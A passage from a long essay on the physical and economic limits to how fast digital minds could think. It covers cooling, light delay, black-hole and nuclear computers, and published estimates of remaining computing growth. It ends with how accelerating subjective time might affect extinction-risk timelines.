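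| Distant parts may lag by 100 subjective ms | 1.2 × 10^9 | 2.4 cm | 35 kW |

The main problem is getting heat across the machine's outer surface, rather than out of its interior. Diamond conducts heat so well that the centre of a solid five-millimetre cube would be only about seven degrees warmer than its surface. Internal fins and channels don't help by themselves, as Earley points out, because heat that leaves an inner surface still has to cross the outer one. A moving coolant can carry more heat across. If channels filled half the cube, and water ran through them at 10 metres per second and warmed by 50 degrees, it would remove about 17 times as much heat as in the base case, but K would rise by a factor of only 2.6. Reaching K = 10^10 would require about five million times the base rate of heat removal.

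Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but the heat is harder to remove. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the Landauer limit is about a quarter of its value at room temperature, so K rises by about half if the coolant still removes a kilowatt per square centimetre. If the rate of cooling fell in proportion to the temperature, K would not rise at all. Sandberg shows that a machine cooled only by radiation can erase bits at a rate that grows as the cube of its temperature, because the heat it radiates grows as the fourth power and the energy needed per bit only as the first. K is then proportional to temperature until the machine fails, which he estimates happens at around 1,000 kelvin for molecular matter.

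Refrigeration saves no energy overall. An ideal refrigerator that moves heat from a cold machine to a room at temperature T uses just enough work to bring the total energy used per erasure back up to kT ln 2, and real refrigerators use more. With refrigeration included, the superconducting memory at five times the limit would therefore use at least five times the room-temperature limit. But the refrigerator can be placed away from the mind, so it needn't add to the heat inside the cube. Cold matters more to a civilisation that wants to get as much thinking as possible from a fixed store of energy than to one that wants to think quickly.

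How much reversible logic can raise the ceiling depends on how fast its parts can switch while still producing less heat than ordinary logic. The break-even step is the step length at which a reversible operation wastes as much heat as the ten erasures it replaces. At speed K, the serial chain allows each step at most 0.001/(K × D) seconds. With D = 20 and a break-even step of 10^-12 seconds, reversible logic stops helping at K = 5 × 10^7, slightly below the ceiling for ordinary logic. If the break-even step is 10^-13 seconds, the ceiling rises to 10^8. Shortening the break-even step by each further factor of ten multiplies K by only 1.8, because the heat per step now grows with K, which turns the cube root into a fourth root. This calculation ignores the extra steps needed to run the computation backwards and the heat from erasing whatever the mind forgets.

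The most important assumption is how much delay the mind can tolerate between its distant parts. If they can lag behind one another by 100 subjective milliseconds, the cube can be a hundred times as wide at a given K, and the ceiling rises to about 10^9. With water also flowing through the cube, K could reach 3 × 10^9. For a mind whose parts must communicate as quickly as those of a human brain, where the fastest fibres cross in about a millisecond, a limit near 10^8 is more reasonable, and reaching it would require hardware millions of times more efficient than today's.

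A mind could briefly exceed its ceiling by letting itself heat up. At K = 10^10 and with one-millisecond crossings, the machine would be a cube 30 micrometres wide that produced 290 kilowatts of heat. If it were solid diamond, it would warm by 500 degrees in about a tenth of a nanosecond, which the mind would experience as roughly one second.

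## Beyond ordinary matter: nuclear, black-hole and time-dilation computers

All the limits so far apply to a machine made of atoms, whose chemical bonds restrict how fast it can switch and how hot it can run. Hotter and denser matter would avoid these restrictions, if anyone could compute with it.

### A one-kilogram computer at full speed

Lloyd asked how much computing the laws of physics would allow in a machine that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its total energy, mc², is 9 × 10^16 joules. HPCwire (2000) compared this to the output of all the world's nuclear power stations over 72 hours. If all of that energy went into switching, the quantum speed limit would allow 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. (This assumes that each operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state, an assumption that Jordan showed can fail.)

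A kilogram of ordinary matter falls far short of this rate because the energy in its nuclei takes no part in switching. Lloyd estimates that it could store about 10^25 bits and flip each one 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. To gain the other ten orders of magnitude, the computer has to convert its particles into a form whose entire energy can take part in switching, and the simplest such form is light.

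Lloyd therefore estimated the memory by treating the litre as a box of photons. A kilogram of light in a litre has a temperature of 590 million kelvin, nearly forty times that of the Sun's core, and its entropy corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Each bit has about 26,000 electronvolts of energy, thousands of times the energy of a chemical bond, and can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. The flip rate is roughly kT/ħ, which is proportional to temperature, so a computer that uses all its memory at the quantum limit must be hotter to run faster.

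A digital mind would gain less from this than the totals suggest. The laptop could hold 2 × 10^16 reference minds, each in a cube 0.36 micrometres wide. Light crosses each cube in 1.2 × 10^-15 seconds, so if a crossing may take one subjective millisecond, K can be at most 8 × 10^11. The laptop stores 100,000 times as many bits per litre as diamond, but the light-delay ceiling on K rises with the cube root of that density, so it is only about fifty times higher than diamond's.

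No known container could hold the laptop together. Light at that density exerts an outward pressure of 3 × 10^19 pascals, nearly 200 million times Sandberg's estimate of the pressure at which diamond would collapse. Lloyd compared the memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and noted that designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because these make the parts easier to control. Xue and Ratner, in *Molecular Electronics*, call it inconceivable that present-day technology could control a computer as hot as this laptop.

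Errors would be a problem even in a perfect container. Correcting an error produces an unwanted bit, which has to leave through the laptop's surface. Radiation at the laptop's own temperature could carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so no more than about one in ten billion could go wrong. At that rate it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun, and would have to replace its entire energy several times per nanosecond. Lloyd saw this as a clear reason to run such a machine below its maximum speed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* adds that gravity unavoidably causes a gradual loss of quantum information, and argues that an ultimate laptop using all its resources would inevitably crash.

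### Compressing the computer to a black hole

The ultimate laptop is extremely parallel. A signal takes 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross it, and each bit can flip nearly ten billion times in that time. A smaller machine would have shorter delays, but squeezing the light heats it, which makes the bits flip faster. If the machine were a tenth as wide, a signal would cross it in a tenth of the time, but each bit would flip 5.6 times as fast, so the number of flips per crossing would fall by less than half. The total number of operations per second would stay the same, because it depends only on the energy.

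The computer becomes fully serial only when it collapses into a black hole. A one-kilogram computer would collapse at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. Lloyd calculates that the hole would store 3.8 × 10^16 bits and still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Each bit would take 7 × 10^-35 seconds to flip, and a signal would take 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel around the horizon to the opposite side, so every bit could influence every other during a single operation.

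Ng derives a general limit on such machines from two inequalities. Let I be the number of bits and ν the number of operations that each performs per second. The energy of a computer of mass m limits the total rate, so Iν can be at most about mc²/ħ. But a heavier computer also has a larger horizon, which takes longer to cross, so ν can be at most about c³/(Gm), where G is the gravitational constant. Multiplying the two makes the mass cancel:

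I × ν² ≤ c⁵ / (ħG).

*Clocks, computers, black holes, spacetime foam, and holographic principle* writes the right-hand side as 1/t_P², where t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. For the reference mind's 10^15 bits, ν can be at most about 6 × 10^35 steps per second. With a serial depth of 20, this gives K ≤ 3 × 10^31. Lloyd's formulas give a lower figure of about K = 4 × 10^30 for the smallest black hole with enough memory, which would weigh 160 grams.

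The 160-gram black hole wouldn't run for long, because black holes lose mass by giving off Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd puts the lifetime of a one-kilogram hole at about 10^-19 seconds, and the lifetime is proportional to the cube of the mass. The 160-gram hole would therefore last around 4 × 10^-22 seconds before releasing all its energy in an explosion equal to 3.5 megatons of TNT. In that time, the mind could live through roughly fifty subjective years. A formula in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* gives lifetimes about 800 times as long, which would allow some 40,000 subjective years.

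It is harder to say whether anyone outside could learn what the mind had thought. According to general relativity, information can enter a black hole but cannot leave. Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation, but according to Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers*, the radiation in his analysis was random and carried no information about what had fallen in. Lloyd relied on later work in string theory, which suggests that the radiation does carry the information out in altered form. If so, a programmer could encode the input in the matter that forms the hole and look for the answer in correlations within the radiation.

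*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* re-examines this idea using newer models of how information escapes. For about the first half of the hole's life, its radiation looks completely random. After that point, called the Page time, one could in principle recover the result by measuring all the radiation emitted so far. Half of the hole's energy is free energy, available for computing, and the other half is heat.

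The same paper explains why the scheme is probably unworkable. Over its lifetime, a hole of mass M performs a number of operations proportional to M⁴, but its storage grows only as M². Errors at a fixed rate would therefore eventually produce more unwanted bits than the hole could hold. The 160-gram hole could tolerate only about one error in 5 × 10^13 operations, and nobody could reach inside to correct it. Reading the answer could be just as difficult, because the hole scrambles information so thoroughly that decoding the radiation may be like breaking a very strong cipher. The paper concludes that it is hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program a black hole or decode its output.

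Lloyd's speed and memory figures follow from well-tested formulas, but the claim that a black hole could run a chosen program does not. He points out that almost any quantum system with controllable interactions can perform any computation, which is some reason for optimism. But no existing theory of quantum gravity shows how to control the interactions at a black hole's horizon.

### Computing with nuclear matter

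Dead stars contain matter far denser than diamond but short of collapse. In a white dwarf, carbon nuclei form a lattice within a dense gas of electrons. Sandberg's 1999 review suggests storing each bit as a choice between two isotopes, carbon-12 and carbon-13, which would allow up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre. Neutron stars are denser still, with around 10^38 neutrons and protons in each cubic centimetre. (Sandberg's upper limit of 10^40 bits is about a hundred times too high, because he gives the density in the wrong units.)

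Nuclear matter could also switch much faster. Sandberg puts the characteristic time of processes involving the strong nuclear force at 4 × 10^-24 seconds, compared with 10^-15 seconds for molecules. With a serial depth of 20, such switches would allow K = 10^19. At one bit per particle, the reference mind would fit in a cube 0.2 nanometres wide, about the size of an atom, but light delay would still limit it to K = 1.4 × 10^15.

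Heat would reduce it further. A mind cooled only by radiation could reach K = 7 × 10^6 at 1,000 kelvin, and K would rise in proportion to temperature. Sandberg estimates that nuclear bonds hold up to about 10^9 kelvin, which would allow K = 7 × 10^12. That mind would be a cube 44 nanometres wide and would give off 650 trillion watts, about 30 times humanity's power use.

It is still unknown whether nuclear matter can have any lasting structure. Most of a neutron star is probably a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, which would be a poor medium for storing information. Physicists have suggested that deeper layers contain droplets, rods and sheets of quark matter, in which neutrons and protons have broken down into quarks. Sandberg finds this promising but warns that it doesn't prove stable structures can exist, since quark matter might be uniform.

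A builder would also have to hold the material together. Gravity does this in a neutron star, but a speck removed from the star would fly apart unless pure quark matter is stable by itself, which is an open question. Particle accelerators produce very hot nuclear matter by smashing heavy nuclei together. Lloyd treats one such collision as a computation and calculates that it could perform around 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits, or about one operation per bit, in the 10^-25 seconds it lasts.

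The one large design in Sandberg's review, a computer called Chronos, doesn't solve the problem either. It packs half the mass of a star cluster, 5 × 10^35 kilograms, into a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres and relies on rotation to keep it from collapsing. By the review's formula for a black hole's radius, that much mass would collapse at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Even a ball whose surface moved at nearly the speed of light would have far too little rotation to prevent this.

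### Slowing the observer's clock

Relativity seems to offer a way around every limit on hardware. Clocks run at different rates depending on their motion and their position in a gravitational field, so a slow computer could work for centuries while its user aged only a few years. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) define the time advantage α as the time elapsed for the computer divided by the time elapsed for the observer.

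Steady motion in empty space gives no advantage, because the observer would see a moving computer run slow. The observer has to accelerate, like the travelling twin in the well-known paradox who comes home younger. The most efficient plan is for the observer to accelerate at a constant rate, a, while the computer coasts to the meeting point. If the observer's trip lasts τ by their own clock, the time available to the computer is

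(2c/a) × sinh(aτ/2c).

At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, ten years for the observer give the computer about 170 years, and twenty give it about 29,000.

Quantum theory limits how far this can go. To an accelerating observer, empty space appears warm, an effect named after the physicist William Unruh. An observer who can survive temperatures up to T can therefore accelerate only so hard, and Borsten and Kim show that the advantage obeys

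ln α ≤ πkTτ / ħ.

This bound hardly matters for rockets. Accelerating at one Earth gravity produces a temperature of only 4 × 10^-20 kelvin, and reaching room temperature would take an acceleration nearly 10^22 times as strong. The bound matters because it rules out an infinite advantage, which general relativity alone seems to permit in some settings.

One of these settings is a rotating black hole. An observer who dives in can receive signals from the computer's entire infinite future by the time they reach a second horizon inside the first. Borsten and Kim reply that the hole would evaporate in a finite time. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature could prevent this, but over unlimited time the computer would eventually meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. The advantage is therefore finite. A single dive could still exceed their bound, so they apply the bound to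 the average over many dives and argue that the observer would burn up at the inner horizon and never make a second dive.

In a universe that closed on itself, an observer could circle it without accelerating and so avoid the Unruh effect. But the Casimir effect, an energy that empty space has when its size is limited, would endanger anyone who moved too fast. In de Sitter space, a universe that expands forever, the advantage levels off at a fixed value on long trips.

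Borsten and Kim make a good case that infinite advantages don't exist, but they don't prove it in general. They consider one kind of universe at a time, and their treatment of black holes relies partly on "swampland" conjectures, which are unproven claims about which theories are compatible with quantum gravity.

The outcome matters little for a digital mind, because these schemes slow the observer and leave K unchanged. Moving the mind's hardware out of Earth's gravity would speed it up by less than one part in a billion compared with clocks on the ground. A digital mind could also skip a long wait by pausing. Borsten and Kim exclude observers made purely of information from their bound for a similar reason, since a mind sent as a light signal would experience no time on the way.

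### Which ceiling a forecaster can use

| Machine | Highest K for the reference mind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anything beyond Ng's limit | above about 3 × 10^31 | Excluded by known physics |
| Black hole of 160 grams | 4 × 10^30 | Not excluded, but no known design |
| Nuclear matter cooled by radiation | 7 × 10^12 | Not excluded, but no known design |
| Light, as dense as in Lloyd's laptop | 8 × 10^11 | Not excluded, but no known design |
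| Molecular machine with a coolant | about 10^8 | Designed in outline |

If the conjectures behind Borsten and Kim's argument are correct, infinite time advantages are also excluded. Even the limit in the first row is approximate, because it combines quantum mechanics and gravity without a full theory of quantum gravity.

The ceiling for molecular machines, about K = 10^8, is the one to use for forecasting, because engineers have described memories, switches and cooling for such machines in terms of known materials, though nobody has built one. Sandberg reports that Drexler's mechanical logic, which uses sliding rods, switches in about a nanosecond. At a serial depth of 20, that would limit K to 50,000. Electronic designs based on quantum dots, tiny traps for single electrons, should settle in about a picosecond, which would allow 5 × 10^7 at the same depth. The higher figure of 3 × 10^9,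 for a mind that tolerates slow internal connections, would need switches that take less than a fiftieth of a picosecond, as well as water flowing through the machine.

The ceiling of 10^8 is therefore a limit on known kinds of engineering, and a discovery about dense matter could raise it. A forecast of K = 10^12 depends on such a discovery and on a way to contain matter at hundreds of millions of degrees.

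## Estimates of how many orders of magnitude remain

A ceiling near K = 10^8 would put the fastest molecular minds eight orders of magnitude above human speed. Published estimates of how far computers can still improve range from about two orders of magnitude to forty, mainly because they measure different things: how much faster a switch could flip, how much less energy an operation could use, or how much more computing a dollar or a kilogram of matter could provide. Of these, only switching speed limits K directly.

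Phil Goetz, who took part in the 2009 online exchange about compressing subjective time, wrote there that Michael Vassar had once roughly calculated how far computing power could grow before reaching a limit set by Planck's constant. Goetz remembered the answer as less than 20 orders of magnitude, which he considered surprisingly few. The figure survives only in this secondhand account, which gives no starting point or derivation. Goetz also didn't mention how much energy Vassar had assumed, and Planck's constant sets no limit unless the available energy is specified.

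### Switches, joules and dollars

Sandberg compares the clock rates of present computers with Drexler's ceiling for molecular matter, 10^15 transitions per second, and finds a gap of about five orders of magnitude. In 2002, when a processor ran at around 1 gigahertz, *The Physical Limits of Computing* put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. Clock rates have roughly tripled since then, so the two estimates are consistent.

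Estimates of the limits of energy efficiency depend on which technology they allow. Nearly all present chips use CMOS transistor circuits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech, estimates that such chips could at best perform 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times (2.3 orders of magnitude) as many as chips at the time. Earlier estimates dealt mainly with the energy used by logic, while this one includes the other main uses of energy on a chip. The researchers aimed for accuracy within a factor of ten.

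Forethought accepts the factor of 200 for present designs and then estimates the limit for any chip that erases information. At the Landauer limit, with ten erasures per operation, one joule would be enough for 3 × 10^19 operations. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, so 6.5 orders of magnitude remained. CMOS could not achieve roughly four of those.

According to Frank's 2002 article, a 100-watt computer at the Landauer limit could perform 3.5 × 10^22 bit operations per second, about a million times as many as a processor of that time. Forethought's figure for the gap in 2025 is three million, despite two decades of better chips, largely because the two sources define an operation differently. Frank counted the output of every logic gate, while Forethought counts a whole piece of arithmetic and assumes an ideal circuit that erases only ten bits to do it. If a conventional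 multiplier erases 500 bits, the gap in 2025 was about 70,000, or 4.8 orders of magnitude.

Sandberg's other figure concerns price. He fitted S-shaped curves to historical data on how much computing a dollar buys, a choice he calls pessimistic because such a curve must eventually level off. The median curve still had about 20 orders of magnitude to go, and he found a 95% probability of at least a factor of 100,000. The wide range reflects a weakness in the method. A simple S-curve has the form

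P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the final level and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. Early data can therefore pin down k and the product L·e^(−kt₀), but a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits them equally well.

The cost of electricity makes it doubtful that computing on ordinary chips could get 20 orders of magnitude cheaper. Reaching the Landauer limit would cut electricity costs by a factor of three million. If electricity accounts for only a thousandth of the cost of computing today, computing could get at most three billion times cheaper, or 9.5 orders of magnitude, even if everything else became free. Going further would take cheaper energy or reversible logic.

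A third way of counting compares operations per second for a given amount of energy. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that the two quantum speed limits, one based on average energy and one on energy spread, cannot be improved by combining them. For any average energy and energy spread, some quantum states come arbitrarily close to the longer of the two minimum times, though none reaches it unless the two values are equal. The proof contains no estimate of how far computers have to go, but Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009) reports that, by the physicists' calculation, a perfect quantum computer would be 10^16 times faster than the fastest processors of the day for each unit of energy. Vassar's calculation would fit the description "less than 20" if he counted this way, but it is a guess that he did.

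Lloyd gives the largest estimate, a little over 40 orders of magnitude. This is the gap between a laptop in 2000, which performed about 10^10 operations per second, and his one-kilogram "ultimate laptop", which would perform 5.4 × 10^50. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations per second, which would make the gap 30 orders of magnitude.

### Software and factories

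Forethought is interested in how far AI could progress, so it also counts improvements unrelated to chip quality. It calls the whole analysis a rough research note.

Its figure for software is about 12 orders of magnitude. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation were equally useful in both, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best method of learning, so Forethought adds another four to ten orders. The total is 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle. Almost every step is a guess, but the general claim that software can still improve a lot has some support, since Sandberg notes that better algorithms have often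 contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware.

The estimate for chip production is based on energy supply. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and Forethought supposes that their share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow by a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add about nine more.

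| Estimate | What it counts | Starting point | Orders of magnitude left | Effect on digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassar, as Goetz recalled it | Computing power | Unknown | Under 20 | Unknown |
| Sandberg | Speed of a switch | Computers of about 2018 | 5 | Higher K, until heat limits it |
| *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* | Operations per joule, present technology | Chips of 2023 | 2.3 | More minds per watt, slightly higher K |
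| Forethought | Operations per joule, Landauer limit | Chips of 2025 | 6.5 | More minds per watt, somewhat higher K |
| Levitin and Toffoli, in Physics Today | Operations per second for a given energy | Processors of 2009 | 16 | Faster minds or more of them |
| Sandberg | Computing per dollar | Fitted price data | 20 (median) | More minds per dollar |
| Lloyd | Operations per second in 1 kg of ordinary matter | Laptop of 2000 | 30 | Mostly more minds |
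| Lloyd | Operations per second in 1 kg, any form | Laptop of 2000 | 40 | Faster minds and more of them |
| Forethought | Efficiency of learning | Assumed GPT-6 | 12 | No direct effect on K |
| Forethought | Energy available for chips | World supply in 2025 | 5, or 14 with all sunlight | Only more minds |

### How much of this would raise K

K rises in proportion to switching speed if the serial depth stays the same. At D = 20, a 3 GHz clock allows K = 150,000, and Drexler's ceiling would allow 5 × 10^10, which is 5.5 orders of magnitude more. But heat limits the reference mind to about 10^8, so it could use only about half of those remaining orders of magnitude.

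The limit that heat sets on K rises only with the cube root of energy efficiency, so a thousandfold improvement raises it tenfold. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would raise the limit from about 4 × 10^5 to 6 × 10^7, and the factor of 200 for CMOS would raise it only to about 2 × 10^6. However, the number of minds that a power station can support rises in direct proportion to efficiency. A gigawatt would run ten million reference minds at human speed on 2025 chips and more than 30 trillion at the Landauer limit.

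Lloyd's 40 orders of magnitude can be divided the same way. If memory were no obstacle, a laptop from 2000 would have taken more than a day to compute one subjective second of the reference mind (K = 10^-5). The ultimate laptop could hold 2 × 10^16 such minds, and light delay would limit each to about K = 8 × 10^11. Speed therefore accounts for 17 of the 40 orders and the number of minds for 16. The minds could not use the other seven or so, because the delay in their internal signals would let them use only one in tens of millions of the possible bit flips.

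The 12 orders of magnitude for software measure how much less computing a system could need to learn. A program that learned a language from a millionth of the data would save a great deal of computing, but each of its thoughts would take just as long unless its serial chain were also shorter. Once a mind has all the processors it can use, extra factories and power stations don't speed up its individual thoughts either.

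How far K is from 10^8 depends on what counts as the present speed. The fastest human-scale brain simulation in the comparison by Zanichelli and colleagues ran at K = 0.015, nearly ten orders of magnitude below 10^8. A perfect program on perfectly connected 3 GHz processors would be less than three orders below 10^8. The seven orders in between depend on software, network delays and the number of processors, so engineers could gain them without faster switches.

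### How soon growth would reach a limit

A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, so 20 orders of magnitude take about 66. At two years per doubling, one common version of Moore's law, that would take about 133 years.

| Improvement remaining | Doublings | Years at 18 months each | Years at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 7.6 | 11 | 15 |
| 6.5 orders of magnitude | 22 | 32 | 43 |
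| 16 orders | 53 | 80 | 106 |
| 20 orders | 66 | 100 | 133 |
| 40 orders | 133 | 199 | 266 |

Lloyd estimated that progress through his 40 orders of magnitude would take 250 years if the trend continued, but called it highly unlikely that the trend could last that long. He also wrote in 2000 that two more decades of the same progress would produce computers that process information at the scale of single atoms. Commercial chips in 2020 still used many atoms for each bit. Frank expected the energy needed to switch a transistor to reach the Landauer limit around 2037 if the trend continued. Sandberg forecasts that internet bandwidth will reach its physical limit before 2100 if it keeps growing by 50% a year.

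Levitin told a reporter in 2009 that computers would need "about 75 to 80 years" to reach the quantum limit, an estimate that does not appear in his paper with Toffoli. It matches a 10^16-fold increase in speed at one doubling every 18 months. According to the same news report, the fastest processors were about 30 times as fast as those of ten years before. At that pace, the same increase would take 108 years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, told the reporter that 75 years was extremely optimistic and that Moore's law probably wouldn't last more than another 20 years.

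Cosmology sets a much later limit on Moore's law. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman argued that it cannot continue for more than 600 years for any civilisation. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter moves out of reach. They calculate that a civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules, even if it sent out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it back. The expansion also gives empty space a temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. Dividing the collected energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most the civilisation could ever process.

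Krauss and Starkman don't show how they get from this total to 600 years, but the total is 399 doublings from a single bit, which take 599 years at 18 months each. Starting instead from the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan, and counting one bit per operation, gives about 470 years at 18 months per doubling and 620 at two years. The limit applies to the total amount of computing and doesn't determine K. A civilisation could use up the total with slow minds or fast ones, and the minds could reach their top speed centuries before the total ran out.

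### Doubling in subjective time

All these dates assume that people keep improving computers at a human pace. If digital minds did the research, each improvement could speed up the next. In *COMP/MISC*, a message to a mailing list, Porter (1997) worked through Yudkowsky's suggestion that computing power might then double every two subjective years. Porter assumed that speed would stop rising at about a million times the human level, which he took to be Drexler's guess for machines made of atoms.

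If each doubling takes M subjective years, reaching a top speed K takes M × log₂ K subjective years. A millionfold speed-up is about 20 doublings, so with M = 2 it takes forty. In calendar time each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^19 = 2 − 1/2^19 years,

which is about a minute short of two years. The last ten doublings, in which the minds live through twenty subjective years, fit into 17 hours. Growth then ends, and the minds continue at a constant million subjective years per calendar year.

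The calendar figure is slightly too low. For the first doubling to take two subjective years in one calendar year, the minds must already run at twice human speed. If they start at K = 1 and speed up only when a doubling is complete, the total is four years. If they speed up smoothly, then

dK/dt = (ln 2 / M) × K², so K = 1 / (1 − t ln 2 / M),

and a millionfold speed-up takes 2.9 years. The subjective total is forty years in every case.

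A higher physical limit raises the minds' final speed but adds very little to the calendar time they need to reach it. With a maximum of K = 10^8, they need 53 subjective years instead of 40, but on Porter's schedule the extra doublings take about a minute of calendar time.

Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re*, replied that he didn't believe in any upper limit that such minds couldn't work around. He thought it ridiculous to model these events mathematically, and advised treating Porter's result as a lower limit on how much computing would happen. He was right to distrust the millionfold ceiling, since the limit from heat and size is about a hundred times higher. But he gave no reason to expect a way around light delay or the second law of thermodynamics. He also expected quantum computers to make growth far steeper, but Sandberg points out that they give an exponential advantage only on certain problems,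 and nobody has shown that running a mind is one of them.

Porter looked for a way past atomic matter, and imagined minds creating new universes that stayed connected to the old ones. Total computing power could then double about every 30 million years forever. He noted that even in this very speculative case, signals would take exponentially longer to cross the network as it grew, so any mind spread across it would slow down.

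### What would end growth early

Porter's figure of two years assumes that every part of research speeds up along with thought. Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* argues that Intel's engineers would not fall back to adding transistors at the 1998 rate if they had only the computers of 1998. Engineers rely on more than computers, so progress need not speed up or slow down in step with them. Digital researchers would also think faster, but they would still have to wait for factories, chemical processes and tests.

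If a tenth of the work in each doubling had to happen at its old calendar pace, no doubling could take less than about two and a half months, and a millionfold speed-up would take nearly six years instead of two. The minds would live through around 400,000 subjective years in that time and spend almost all of them waiting. If half the work had to happen at the old pace, the speed-up would take 21 years.

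Diminishing returns could slow growth much more. Porter assumes that the twentieth doubling takes no more thought than the first. In the table, each doubling requires more subjective research than the one before, and the rest of his schedule is unchanged.

| Subjective research needed for each doubling | Calendar years to a millionfold speed-up | Subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 2 | 40 |
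| 1.5 times as much | 4 | 13,000 |
| Twice as much | 20 | 2.1 million |
| Three times as much | 6,600 | 3.5 billion |

If each doubling in speed takes less than twice as much work as the last, the doublings come faster and faster in calendar time. If it takes exactly twice as much, the researchers' faster thinking only cancels out the growing difficulty, and speed doubles every year, as in an ordinary Moore's law. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. Forethought likewise expects that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches physical limits.

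Growth in clock rates, which matters most for K, stalled in the mid-2000s. Physics Today described newer processors as getting hotter sooner than they were getting faster. Adding cores kept Moore's law going but did little to speed up computations whose steps must run one after another. Extrapolating the growth of total computing power therefore can't be used to predict when K will reach its ceiling.

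Cost could limit speed even where a faster machine is possible. Sandberg expects speeds to settle where the cost of going faster cancels out the gain. On Hanson's account of emulated workers, this point would lie somewhere above the top cheap speed, beyond which each subjective year costs more. Where the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, as in some kinds of financial trading, Sandberg thinks it can be rational to exceed this point for a while to drive slower rivals out of the market. Owners might also overinvest in speed. The economic limit could therefore differ between occupations, with the fastest minds in those where being first pays most.

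## Whether faster subjective time shortens a civilisation's survival

Speeding up subjective time would itself be dangerous if the risk of extinction builds up with subjective rather than calendar time. In 2009 Phil Goetz argued that accelerating change could cut life's remaining time from tens of millions of calendar years to about two thousand, or even about forty.

### Goetz's argument

He began with the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. According to a book he quotes, some of the bomb's makers had calculated a chance of three in a million that the explosion would set the whole atmosphere alight, and they went ahead. Goetz supposed that once a century someone in a conflict takes a gamble with the same odds of ending all life. If p is the chance that one gamble ends in disaster, the average number of centuries until that happens is

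Σ n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 1/p.

With p = 0.000003 this is 333,000 centuries, or 33.3 million years. (Goetz prints 33.8 million, a small slip, and rounds it to 34 million.)

Goetz then took these to be subjective years. He reasoned that if change accelerates, important events and opportunities for disaster both come ever closer together in calendar time. He concluded that life has about 2,000 calendar years left if K doubles every 100 years, and about 40 if it doubles every two years. He took the two-year doubling time from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and did not recommend it.

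These two results are roughly right. A civilisation that starts at K = 1 and doubles its speed every T years will have lived through S subjective years after

t = T × log₂(1 + S ln 2 / T)

calendar years. For S = 33.3 million, this gives about 1,780 years if T is 100 and 47 if T is two. Goetz seems to have divided his first answer by fifty to get the second, but the faster schedule needs more doublings to use up the same subjective time, 23.5 instead of 17.8. Strictly, these are the dates by which the average subjective lifetime runs out. The average calendar lifetime is slightly shorter, about 1,700 and 45 years, because a civilisation that is lucky enough to live through twice as much subjective time gains only about one more doubling period.

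Because of the logarithm, the size of the starting risk also matters little. A risk a thousand times smaller would add only ten doublings, which take 1,000 years on the slow schedule and 20 on the fast one. Goetz thought his figure too low, and others assume a much higher risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how technology affects survival, sets the present hazard rate (the chance of extinction per unit of time) at about 0.1% a year, to match a widely cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. That is 33,000 times Goetz's rate. If it applied to each subjective year, the spans would be about 300 calendar years on the slow schedule and 17 on the fast one.

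### What a ceiling on speed would change

Goetz cited Vassar's estimate and accepted that physics would eventually stop K from growing, but he added that an increase of two orders of magnitude would be enough to kill us.

His dates are the same whether the limit on K is about 10^8, the ceiling for a molecular machine, or 10^30, because K has reached only about 2 × 10^5 on the slow schedule and 10^7 on the fast one by the time 33.3 million subjective years have passed. A limit well below those values would change the dates a great deal.

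| Highest possible K | Calendar years until 33.3 million subjective years have passed, K doubling every 100 years | The same, K doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 million | 33 million |
| 100 | 334,000 | 333,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 3,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,780 | 70 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,780 | 47 |

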